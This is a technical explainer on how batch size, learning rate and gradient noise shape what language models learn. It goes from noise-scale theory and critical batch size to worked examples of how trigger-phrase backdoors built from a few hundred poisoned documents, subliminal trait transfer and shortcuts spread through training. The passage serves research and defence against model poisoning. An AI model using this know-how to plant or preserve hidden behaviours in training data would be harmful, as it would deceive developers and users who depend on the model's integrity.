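# Batch size, learning rate and gradient noise: how training settings affect the learning of subtle unwanted behaviors

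## What are batch size, learning rate and gradient noise, and which behaviors are at issue?

Batch size and learning rate are two settings that a developer chooses before training a neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training repeatedly adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The batch size (B) is the number of examples used to compute each adjustment, and the learning rate (η) sets how far each adjustment moves the weights. Because each batch is a random sample of the data, every adjustment is partly random, and this randomness is called gradient noise. Researchers have studied at length how these settings affect the speed of training and the accuracy of the trained network. They have studied less whether these settings affect how likely a network is to learn small unwanted patterns in its data, such as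 a phrase that an attacker planted or a quirk of the model that generated the training text.

### A training step

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, and each entry tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Moving every weight a short way in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method, does this with an average over B randomly chosen examples:

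θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ, where gₜ = (1/B) × (the sum of the gradients of the B examples)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights at step t. A step is one application of the rule, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. A dataset of 10,000 examples gives 1,000 steps per epoch at B = 10 and 100 steps at B = 100.

Experiments on batch size are hard to interpret because changing the batch size also changes either the number of updates or the number of examples processed. Suppose a researcher trains for three epochs at B = 10 and at B = 100, with the same learning rate. The run at B = 100 makes 300 updates instead of 3,000, so it may have learned less of everything. If both runs instead get 3,000 updates, the run at B = 100 processes ten times as many examples. In its guide to tuning neural networks, Google warns developers to distinguish between these two training budgets and to retune the learning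 rate whenever they change the batch size. To isolate the effect of batch size, an experimenter needs to compare runs with equal data, equal loss on the main task, and a learning rate tuned for each batch size.

Developers of language models often measure batch size in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists a batch of 512 text sequences, or 4,194,304 tokens, for pretraining a model with 7 billion weights. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on general text. Batches have grown a great deal. In the published settings of large models collected in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026), the batch size reaches 3.2 million tokens for GPT-3 (2020) and 94.4 million for the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 (2026). According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that model's developers trained it on 45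 trillion tokens in batches of 100.6 million, which takes about 447,000 steps. They raised the learning rate to 0.00026 over the first 2,000 steps, held it there until 28 trillion tokens, and then lowered it to a tenth of that value. Such schedules are common, so a single figure for a run's learning rate is normally the peak.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a pretrained model to a chosen dataset, uses smaller values than pretraining. One such phase in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used 2.9 million examples, two epochs, batches of a million tokens and a learning rate of 0.000025. Many experiments on unwanted behavior use far smaller batches of a few dozen examples.

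### Why a larger batch is less noisy

A batch gradient estimates the gradient over all the data, much as a poll estimates an election result. Take a single weight, and let σ² be the variance of its gradient from one example to the next. If the B examples are independent draws, their gradients add up to a sum with variance Bσ². Dividing that sum by B divides its variance by B², which leaves

variance of gₜ = Bσ² / B² = σ² / B.

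*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) states the same law for all the weights at once. The covariance matrix of the batch gradient is Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. A larger batch makes each estimate of the average direction more reliable without changing that direction. The improvement is slow because the typical error shrinks only as 1/√B.

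Suppose, as an invented example, that the per-example gradients for one weight have mean 1 and standard deviation 8. At B = 16, the batch gradient has standard deviation 2 and, if its distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the wrong sign in about 31% of steps. At B = 256, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the sign is wrong in about 2% of steps. The gradient noise scale, a common summary of how noisy a task is, also compares the gradients' variance with their mean. The learning rate η multiplies both the mean and the noise, so the random part of one update has standard deviation ησ/√B, where σ is the standard deviation of the per-example gradients.

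The 1/B law assumes independent draws, but most training programs draw each example only once per epoch. *The Impact of the Mini-batch Size on the Variance of Gradients* (Qian and Klabjan, 2020) derives the exact factor for a batch of B distinct examples out of n, which is (n − B) / (B(n − 1)) instead of 1/B. With 10,000 examples and a batch of 100, the exact variance is about 1% lower than the 1/B law predicts. With a batch of 5,000 it is about half the predicted value, and when the batch is the whole dataset it is zero.

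Both formulas compare batch sizes at the same weights. Two runs with different batch sizes soon reach different weights, where the gradients of single examples may vary more or less from one another. Qian and Klabjan proved that in linear regression the gradient variance still falls as batch size grows, at every step of training. For a two-layer linear network, their proof covers only batches above a threshold size. Neither result extends to large language models, though it is widely accepted that small batches are noisier there too.

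Few developers train language models with plain SGD. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, as the default for most production fine-tuning. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and a running average of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, then multiplies by the learning rate η. Each weight therefore gets its own step size, and a weight whose gradients are usually large moves about as far as one whose gradients are usually small.

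This rescaling matters for theory because many results about gradient noise concern plain SGD, where the ratio η/B sets the noise strength. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* tested whether that ratio also governs training under AdamW, using nine pairs of training runs on a small language model. Both runs in a pair had the same η/B at every step and the same total number of tokens, but one lowered η over time while the other kept η constant and raised B. In all nine pairs, the run that lowered η ended with the lower loss, by margins from 0.017 to 0.743. The margins were widest where the other run had to use a very small constant η, so part of the difference is probably due to its weights moving too little overall. Still, predictions based on η/B alone need a separate check under Adam.

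### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

A developer who fine-tunes a model can update every weight, which is full fine-tuning, or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) PQ

P has only r columns and Q has only r rows, where r is the rank. The constant α scales the addition. At rank 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights for GPT-3 and a third of the memory. LoRA also typically uses a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives typical rates of 0.0001 to 0.0003 for LoRA and 0.00001 to 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. An experiment that compares the two methods at their usual settings therefore also compares two learning rates.

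### Rare signals, weak signals and shortcuts

Unwanted patterns reach the gradient in different ways, and there is no reason to expect one setting to act on all of them alike.

A rare signal is strong in a few training examples and absent from the rest. The standard case is a backdoor. An attacker plants documents in which a trigger phrase comes just before some odd behavior, and the trained model behaves normally until its input contains the phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built such documents from a stretch of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Models of 600 million to 13 billion weights all learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data contained 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made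 up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A typical batch in such a run contains no poisoned documents, and when one does appear, its gradient is averaged with those of all the other examples in the batch.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model shows the planted behavior. In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, the trigger was meant to switch the model from English to German, so the rate was the share of triggered outputs that switched. They also counted how often the model stayed in English when the prompt had no trigger or had a phrase that resembled it. Without those checks, a model that switched to German at random would be mistaken for a successful attack.

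A weak signal is present in many examples and shifts each of them only slightly. For example, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love cats, had it continue lists of numbers, threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers, and trained a student model on the rest. The student can still come to favor cats, even though no list mentions an animal. This effect is called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients during this kind of training have a small but consistent component in the direction of the teacher's trait. Training therefore keeps pushing the student slightly toward the trait, although the differences between examples are much larger.

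The effect also occurs with training data less artificial than number lists. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), three student models picked up their teachers' value preferences from ordinary tasks that included no opinion questions.

The measure here is preference transfer, how often the trained student expresses the teacher's preference. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave the student 50 prompts, collected 100 answers to each, and calculated the share that contained the target word. That share means little without the model's rate before fine-tuning, which was already 8.9% for "wolf". Direct questions can also miss the effect. Feng and colleagues found that many students answer "Qwen", the name of the underlying model, when asked for their favorite animal, but still include the teacher's animal in a short story. They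 recommend scoring answers to everyday requests as well.

A shortcut is an easy pattern that predicts the answer in most training examples but fails outside them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the subject, uses the running example of sorting photographs into land birds and water birds. Land birds mostly appear against land and water birds against water, so the background usually predicts the label. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that in the standard dataset, Waterbirds, 73% of the training images show land birds on land and 22% show water birds on water; the other 5% break the pattern. A network that used only the background would score 95% on the training set. This signal is easy to find because it appears in most images in nearly every batch. Here, gradient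 noise might matter by changing how much the network also learns about the bird.

Average accuracy hides reliance on a shortcut, so researchers look at the examples where the shortcut fails. They usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network handles worst. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) also measures reliance by the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), a network trained without any images that broke the usual pairing of bird and background reached a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. When the experimenters removed the backgrounds from the test images, worst-group accuracy was close to 94%. The network had learned to recognize the birds but still relied on the background. Low worst-group accuracy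 is therefore stronger evidence about what a network uses than about what it has learned.

### How developers choose the settings

In practice, developers choose the batch size for reasons unrelated to these signals. Google's guide treats it as a matter of training speed and advises against using it to improve results on validation data, the held-out examples used to check a model. It generally recommends the largest batch the hardware supports, which is usually limited by memory. Some developers get past that limit with gradient accumulation, adding up the gradients of several small batches before making one update.

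Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, recommend nearly the opposite, which is to use the smallest batch that still keeps the hardware working at full speed. They tested batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. Once they adjusted Adam so that its running average of squared gradients covered the same number of tokens at every batch size, small batches did as well as large ones or better for the same amount of computation, and tolerated a wider range of other settings. However, they judged batch sizes by the usual criteria of loss, speed, memory and ease of tuning.

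Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the field judges optimizers by how fast they reach a low loss and neglects how they change the solution. In one demonstration, they trained small networks on three image tasks in turn, with the same batch size for every optimizer and settings tuned separately for each. Networks trained with the Shampoo optimizer forgot less of the earlier tasks than networks trained with SGD or AdamW. The experiment compared optimizers on toy networks, so it gives no estimate of how batch size or learning rate affects a language model.

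According to Google's guide, a developer who tunes everything else well can reach the same validation performance at any batch size. Even if that is right, batch size may still affect whether a model learns unwanted signals, because validation often doesn't test for them. Ordinary validation data does not contain an attacker's trigger phrase, and a student model trained on number lists gets no validation questions about animals. Validation images usually come from the same source as the training images, so a background that predicts the label in training also predicts it in validation. Two runs could therefore have the same validation loss but differ widely in attack success rate or preference transfer.

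## How is gradient noise measured, and when does a larger batch stop helping?

The standard measure of gradient noise is the gradient noise scale, which McCandlish and colleagues derived in 2018 to estimate how large a batch can get before adding examples wastes computation. They calculated how much a single training step lowers the loss, on average, when the gradient comes from a batch of B examples. The noise scale is expressed as a number of examples. Updates from batches much smaller than this are mostly noise, and once a batch is much larger, adding more examples hardly improves the update.

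### The loss after one noisy step

Let G be the true gradient, meaning the average over the whole training distribution, and let |G| be its length. The calculation also needs the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Over a short step the loss is roughly quadratic, so an update with the true gradient and learning rate η gives

L(θ − ηG) ≈ L(θ) − η|G|² + ½η² GᵀHG.

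The term η|G|² is the gain from moving downhill. The last term reduces that gain, because the slope changes along the way and a long step overshoots.

A batch gradient g equals G on average and has covariance Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. The average gain therefore stays the same. The cost rises, because the noise also pushes the weights along directions in which the loss curves upward:

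average of L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η|G|² + ½η² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and tr(HΣ) adds up the gradient variance with more weight on sharply curved directions. The right-hand side is a quadratic in η, and its lowest point lies at

η_best = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B), with η_max = |G|² / (GᵀHG) and B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG).

Putting this learning rate back into the formula gives the largest drop in loss that one step can achieve on average:

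ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), with ΔL_max = ½|G|⁴ / (GᵀHG).

B_noise is the full form of the gradient noise scale. When the batch size B equals B_noise, a step makes half the progress that a noiseless gradient would allow. A step makes a tenth of that progress when B is B_noise/9, and nine tenths when B is nine times B_noise. Raising the batch size from B_noise/9 to B_noise therefore makes each step five times as productive, but another ninefold increase less than doubles the progress per step. The best learning rate follows the same curve, growing in proportion to B for small batches and then leveling off. Rules for rescaling the learning rate start from this relationship. A learning rate more than twice the best one raises the loss on average.

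The Hessian of a large network is too big to compute in full. If the loss curved equally in every direction, H would cancel out of the formula and leave the simple noise scale:

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|².

The simple noise scale is the total variance of the single-example gradients, summed over all weights, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. For a single weight whose gradients have mean 1 and standard deviation 8, it is 64 examples. At that batch size, the standard deviation of the batch gradient is 1, equal to its mean. McCandlish and colleagues call the assumption of equal curvature unrealistic, but in their experiments the two forms usually differed only by a small constant factor. Nearly everyone who reports a noise scale reports the simple form.

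### Estimating the noise scale from two batch sizes

The simple noise scale is cheap to estimate because noise makes gradients longer. On average, the squared length of a batch gradient is

|G|² + tr(Σ)/B.

Measuring this at two batch sizes gives two equations with two unknowns. Suppose, as an invented example, that the average squared length is 51 for batches of 8 and 7.25 for batches of 64. Then

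tr(Σ) = (51 − 7.25) / (1/8 − 1/64) = 400

|G|² = (64 × 7.25 − 8 × 51) / (64 − 8) = 1

and the noise scale is 400 examples. Only about a seventh of the squared length at B = 64 comes from the true gradient, and the rest is noise.

Developers who train on many processors get these numbers with almost no extra computation. Each processor computes a gradient on its own share of the batch, and the program then averages these gradients. The gradient lengths before and after averaging are the small-batch and large-batch measurements.

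The estimate of |G|² is the weak point because it is a small difference between large numbers. If the second measurement in the example had been 7 instead of 7.25, an error of about 3%, the estimated noise scale would have been 563 instead of 400. A somewhat larger error in the same direction would make the estimate of |G|² negative. McCandlish and colleagues therefore average the two quantities separately over many steps before dividing.

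### Critical batch size

The one-step formula also predicts how many steps a whole run needs. If noise halves the progress of each step, the run needs twice as many steps. Let S_min be the number of steps needed to reach a given loss with enormous batches, and E_min the number of examples needed with tiny ones. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as B_crit = E_min/S_min, and the theory predicts that it roughly equals the noise scale. A run at batch size B then needs

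steps = S_min (1 + B_crit/B) and examples = E_min (1 + B/B_crit).

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. At a tenth of that size, it uses only 10% more examples than the minimum but takes 11 times the minimum number of steps. At ten times the critical size, it takes only 10% more steps than the minimum but uses 11 times the minimum number of examples.

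Below the critical batch size, runs that have seen the same number of examples have about the same loss, while far above it, loss is about the same for runs that have taken the same number of steps. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a recent example of the small-batch case, in which models were trained on 10.4 billion tokens with the learning rate tuned separately for each batch size. The best loss varied by no more than 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by no more than 0.004 when batches of 2 million were included. In that range, a researcher could change the batch size eightfold with equal data and almost equal loss, so a difference in some unwanted behavior would be hard to attribute to undertraining.

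To test the prediction, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks on a range of tasks, tuning the learning rate at each batch size, and compared the critical batch size with the simple noise scale. Some of their results, early in training and averaged over a run:

| Task | Critical batch size, early | Critical batch size, average | Simple noise scale, early | Simple noise scale, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
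| MNIST, handwritten digits (images) | 20 | 200 | 50 | 900 |
| ImageNet, photographs (images) | 1,000 | 15,000 | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| Autoencoder, which reproduces its input (images) | 10 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Billion Word, language modeling (tokens) | 700 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 1v1, a video game (frames) | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |

The noise scale roughly predicts the critical batch size across tasks where that size varies by a factor of tens of thousands, but it predicts the exact value poorly. Its estimate was twenty times too low for the autoencoder and more than four times too high for the digits.

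Both quantities usually grow during training. McCandlish and colleagues expected this because the true gradient shrinks as the network approaches a minimum, while the variance between examples stays roughly constant. The variance may also grow. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) tested language models of 100 million to 1 billion weights by moving the weights set distances from their starting values in random directions, and found more gradient noise at larger distances. This is indirect evidence about real training runs, because training does not move weights in random directions.

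The noise scale also depends on the settings of the run in which it is measured. In one experiment, McCandlish and colleagues briefly cut the ratio η/B, which they relate to a "temperature" of training, to a sixteenth of its value by lowering η, raising B, or both. Each time, the simple noise scale rose about sixteenfold, then returned to roughly its old level once they restored the settings. They attribute this to noise keeping the weights some way up the sides of a valley in the loss, where the true gradient is fairly large. With less noise, the weights settle closer to the bottom and the true gradient shrinks, which raises the noise scale. A learning rate that is too low therefore inflates the noise scale.

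### What holds for language models

The GPT-3 technical report mentions the noise scale, and others have since worked on better ways to estimate it. But the derivation assumes plain SGD, and the simple form also assumes equal curvature in all directions. Language model training usually satisfies neither assumption. The formula for the simple noise scale doesn't include the optimizer, though the optimizer alone can make a large difference. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) found much larger critical batch sizes with Adam and with K-FAC, an optimizer that corrects for curvature, than with SGD.

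Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly. They took checkpoints of two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and started several short runs with different batch sizes from each checkpoint. A run with k times the original batch size had √k times the original learning rate. They compared the losses after 2 billion tokens and defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss was within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller batch size.

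In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, grew quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or nearly 17 million tokens. The simple noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and in the 7-billion-weight model it did not follow the same trend over training.

The early growth suggests using small batches at the start of a run and larger ones later, which is called batch size warmup. Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model on 608 billion tokens, starting with batches of 1,024 documents and doubling the batch size at 168 billion tokens and again at 503 billion. They then trained for another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. One comparison run kept the batch size at 1,024 documents throughout, and another kept it at 4,096.

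| Run | Loss after 608 billion tokens | Final loss | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size warmup | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 43% |
| Fixed batch of 1,024 | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 0% |
| Fixed batch of 4,096 | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 75% |

Warmup gave the lowest loss, but the final losses differ by at most 0.0073, less than the 0.01 that the researchers had treated as measurement noise. It is safer to conclude that warmup saved 43% of the steps without visibly raising training loss. The fixed large batch saved more steps and ended with only slightly higher loss. The fixed small batch did best on the correct answers to a set of question-answering tests, with 0.9999 bits per byte (lower is better), against 1.0076 for warmup and 1.0193 for the large batch. These gaps are also small, but the ranking differs from the ranking by training loss.

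Developers now use such schedules in larger runs. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, describe a model with 23 billion weights whose batch grew in six jumps from about 1 million to 25 million tokens over 2 trillion tokens of training. They use the simple noise scale as an intuition about where larger batches stop helping, not as an exact estimate. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that raising the batch from 2 million to 6 million tokens gave a lower training loss than a fixed batch of 4 million. Gradient noise changes during runs like these, so a single batch size in a table of settings can't describe it.

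### Noise scale, loss and model size

The largest public collection of noise measurements, *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports the simple noise scale more than the OLMo experiments do. It covers 433 training runs of image classifiers, language models and image-generating diffusion models, ranging from 11 million to 1 billion weights. For each type of model, the researchers varied model size, batch size and learning rate, and they trained every model with AdamW.

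At the same training loss, small and large models of a given type had roughly the same noise scale. Larger models reached higher noise scales mainly because they reached lower losses. McCandlish and colleagues had seen the same pattern in an older kind of language model. Researchers can therefore measure the noise scale on a small model and apply it to a larger one at the same loss. The finding also affects comparisons of unwanted behavior across model sizes. If a small and a large model train at the same batch size and the large one reaches a lower loss, its gradients are noisier relative to their signal.

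The measured noise scale depended a good deal on the learning rate. For one language model at a fixed batch size, multiplying the learning rate by 8 and by 16 changed the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. But runs with well-tuned learning rates had similar noise scales throughout training, even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16.

Aach and colleagues also compared the noise scale with the critical batch size, which they defined as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more examples than a run with the smallest batch to reach the same loss. The noise scale underestimated the critical batch size for language and diffusion models and overestimated it for image classifiers. The gap for language models was much smaller than the several orders of magnitude that Merrill and colleagues reported. Part of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of critical batch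 size. Aach and colleagues argue that the OLMo test, which checks whether the loss recovers, comes closer to finding the largest batch that does not break training. Loss falls very slowly late in a run, so a run with a batch that wastes much of its data might still end up with a loss within 0.01 of the others after 2 billion tokens.

Neither dataset establishes how inaccurate the noise scale is for the largest current models. The largest OpenGNS models have 1 billion weights, and most settings have only one run. The measurements also use raw gradients, not the rescaled ones that AdamW uses to update the weights.

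### An average over all directions

Even a perfect estimate of the noise scale would leave open whether a model picks up a particular unwanted behavior. Both tr(Σ) and |G|² are sums over every direction in which the weights can move. Learning a behavior means moving some way along one direction, or a few. For a direction u of length 1, the corresponding ratio is

noise scale along u = uᵀΣu / (uᵀG)²,

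the variance of the single-example gradients along u divided by the square of their mean along u. This number can be far above or far below the overall noise scale.

In an invented example with only two directions, the gradients along the direction that improves the main task have mean 10 and variance 10,000, which gives a noise scale of 100 examples. Along the direction that produces an unwanted behavior, the mean is 0.1. If the variance there is 100, the noise scale along that direction is 10,000 examples. If the variance is 0.01, it is one example. The overall noise scale is about 100 in both cases, because the main task contributes nearly all of the total variance and squared mean. At a batch size of 1,000, however, the push toward the unwanted behavior would be mostly noise in the first case and almost perfectly steady in the second.

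McCandlish and colleagues warned that different components of the gradient can have very different noise scales. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) shows that the effect of a larger batch can be concentrated in a tiny share of directions in a real language model. Partway through training, Dang and colleagues raised the batch from 128,000 to 2 million tokens and rescaled the learning rate, which made the loss worse than in a run that kept the small batch. They then repeated the switch but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 most sharply curved directions out of about 85 million. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the loss gap over the next 8% of training, while doing the same for 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%. The effect disappeared near the end of training, when the learning rate was falling. The directions were chosen by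 curvature alone, so the experiment does not measure how noisy each one was.

*Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) measured gradient noise along a single direction for Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on a sentence sentiment classification task. The experimenters picked one random direction, shifted the weights slightly forward and backward along it, and estimated the slope from the difference in loss. They repeated this with 200 batches at each of several batch sizes. The noise in the estimates fell to the size of the slope itself at a batch size of about 128 to 256 examples.

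The same measurement would work for a direction that carries an unwanted behavior, if the researcher knows the direction. Someone who planted the behavior could look for the direction by comparing models trained with and without the planted data. A developer who does not know what the data contains cannot make this comparison, and the overall noise scale is not a substitute for it.

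## How do batch size and learning rate decide whether a small signal is learned?

With equal data, a large-batch run takes fewer steps, so it moves the weights a shorter distance unless the learning rate is also raised. This often affects a small signal more than gradient noise does. A simple model illustrates why, though unlike a real network, it assumes that each example pushes the weights equally hard throughout training.

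### Movement and noise along one direction

Suppose a fraction p of the training examples pushes the weights in one direction with strength s, while the other examples have no average effect in that direction. The average push is then ps. Let σ be the standard deviation of single-example gradients along the same direction. One step of SGD moves the weights by ηps on average and adds noise with standard deviation ησ/√B. Over T steps the average push adds up T times, but independent noise partly cancels and grows only as √T:

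expected movement = ηTps

random spread = ησ√(T/B)

movement / spread = ps√(TB) / σ

TB is the number of examples processed. The ratio of movement to spread therefore depends on that number, not on the learning rate or how the examples are divided into batches.

With 100,000 examples, ps = 0.01 and σ = 1, a run at B = 10 makes 10,000 steps, with an expected movement of 100η and a spread of about 32η. At B = 100, the run makes 1,000 steps, with an expected movement of 10η and a spread of about 3.2η. The ratio of movement to spread is about 3.2 in both runs, so the noise in small batches does not hide the signal. But the run with the larger batch moves only a tenth as far, so it needs ten times the learning rate to move the same distance.

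The spread is how much runs on different random samples of data would differ. In this model, two runs that make one pass over the same dataset in different orders end at exactly the same point, because they add up the same pushes.

### Ten poisoned examples in 10,000

The model depends on p and s only through their product. A weak signal in every example (p = 1, s = 0.01) therefore produces the same expected movement as a strong signal in one example per thousand (p = 0.001, s = 10), even though the first is spread across all the examples and the second is concentrated in a few.

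Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 10 poisoned examples of strength 10, and the clean examples contribute noise with σ = 1. At B = 1, one pass takes 10,000 steps. Ten of those steps use a poisoned example, and each moves the weights by 10η, for a total of 100η. At B = 32, one pass takes 313 steps, and about 3% of the batches contain a poisoned example. SGD averages each poisoned example with 31 others, so each contributes about 0.31η and all ten contribute about 3.1η.

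Averaging over a batch of 32 divides the push of every example by 32, whether clean or poisoned, so the larger batch does not weaken the poison relative to the clean examples. The spread from the clean examples falls from 100η to 3.1η. If the developer multiplies the learning rate by 32, the poisoned examples again move the weights by 100η.

### What changes with Adam

For a weight whose batch gradients have mean ps and variance σ²/B, Adam's running average of squared gradients settles near (ps)² + σ²/B. Adam divides by the square root of that average, which is about σ/√B when noise dominates, so the average step is ηps√B/σ. A dataset of N examples allows N/B steps, which gives

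expected movement over N examples = ηNps / (σ√B).

The spread is about η√(N/B), so the ratio of movement to spread is ps√N/σ, the same as for SGD. The movement now varies inversely with the square root of the batch size, so in the run with 100,000 examples, a tenfold larger batch cuts the movement by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10. The table also covers other learning rates and a run with ten times the data. All movements and spreads are multiples of the original learning rate.

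| Run | Steps | Examples | SGD movement (spread) | Adam movement (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 10, original η | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 (32) | 316 (100) |
| B = 100, original η | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 (3.2) | 100 (32) |
| B = 100, η × 3.2 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 32 (10) | 316 (100) |
| B = 100, η × 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 (32) | 1,000 (316) |
| B = 100, original η, same steps | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 (10) | 1,000 (100) |

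Noise dominates when B is well below σ²/(ps)², the noise scale along this direction, which is 10,000 examples here. When B is well above it, Adam divides by roughly ps, so each step moves the weight by about η however weak the signal is. Movement over a fixed dataset then falls as 1/B, as with SGD. Dang and colleagues derived the same change for a simpler optimizer that uses only the sign of the averaged gradient. In their simulations, the best learning rate grew roughly as √B in noisy directions and closer to linearly with B in directions with high curvature and little noise.

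Under Adam, changing the batch size can therefore shift the balance between the main task and a weak signal. Suppose one weight serves the main task and has a noise scale of one example, while another carries the weak signal and has a noise scale of 10,000. If a developer raises B from 10 to 100 and η tenfold, the first weight moves about as far as before, while the second moves 3.2 times as far. In this model, the combination favors the weak signal, which it would not do under plain SGD.

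Some weights, such as those that represent a trigger word found nowhere else in the data, receive a gradient only from poisoned examples. Adam's running average of squared gradients keeps a fraction β₂ of its old value at each step and gives the newest squared gradient a weight of 1 − β₂. With β₂ = 0.95, a common choice for language models, little of the last poisoned example's contribution remains when the next one arrives. Adam then divides the new gradient by little more than √0.05 times its own size. Ignoring momentum, each of the ten poisoned examples moves such a weight by about 4.4η at B = 1 and 3.7η at B = 32. With SGD, the same increase in batch size shrinks the movement by a factor of 32. The square-root relation is a better guide for most weights, because they also receive gradients from clean examples.

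### The linear and square-root rules

Developers who change the batch size usually want training to proceed as before, which in the model means keeping the movement over a fixed dataset constant. SGD's movement is proportional to η/B, so η should grow in proportion to B. Adam's movement is proportional to η/√B when noise dominates, so η should grow in proportion to √B. Both rules also keep the spread constant.

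Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, popularized the linear rule with a related argument. They compared k small steps with one step on all k batches together, taken at k times the learning rate. If the gradients hardly change during the small steps, both methods end at nearly the same weights. This assumption fails early in training, when the network changes quickly, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs. With this warmup, an image classifier trained on ImageNet lost no accuracy as the batch grew from 256 to 8,192 images, but accuracy fell rapidly with larger batches.

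If the batch grows by a factor κ, the square-root rule for Adam multiplies the learning rate η by √κ. Both of Adam's running averages must also discount old gradients faster per step, because each step now covers more data. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) derived the rule in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*. They began with a constant gradient plus noise, as in the model above, and then proved that the rule approximately preserves the course of training for more general losses when noise dominates and steps are small. In their tests, accuracy with large and small batches differed by at most 3 percentage points on a small image dataset. In larger experiments, the gap was at most 1.5 points for image classifiers and, for language models, 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

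Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, extended the rule to weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights that AdamW applies. Weight decay should also grow by √κ. The best base learning rate for their language models stayed the same across batch sizes only when they used the rule. According to *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), rules of this kind keep the loss constant only below the critical batch size.

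Some evidence also goes against the rules. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) argues that the corresponding rule for RMSprop, a relative of Adam, preserves the equation describing training but changes its starting point. When Marek and colleagues tuned Adam for a language model with 30 million weights, the best learning rate rose only about threefold between B = 1 and B = 1,024, while the square-root rule predicts a 32-fold rise. Dang and colleagues tested 216 combinations of scaling rules on a language model trained partly with the Muon optimizer and partly with AdamW, and 648 on an image classifier. The best combination for the language model kept the learning rates unchanged and raised Muon's weight decay in proportion to B. For the image classifier, the best combination raised the learning rates in proportion to the square root of B and kept weight decay unchanged.

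A learning rate tuned for the main task may therefore not keep movement along a small signal constant. If the learning rate rises threefold from B = 1 to B = 1,024, as Marek and colleagues found, the noise-dominated formula implies that the large-batch run would move only 3/32, or about a tenth, as far toward a weak signal, even though both runs are well tuned.

### Where the model breaks down

Real losses curve, so the push weakens as the weights move and disappears once they reach a balance point. If the curvature along the direction is h, the balance point lies at a distance ps/h, and SGD's average position after T steps is

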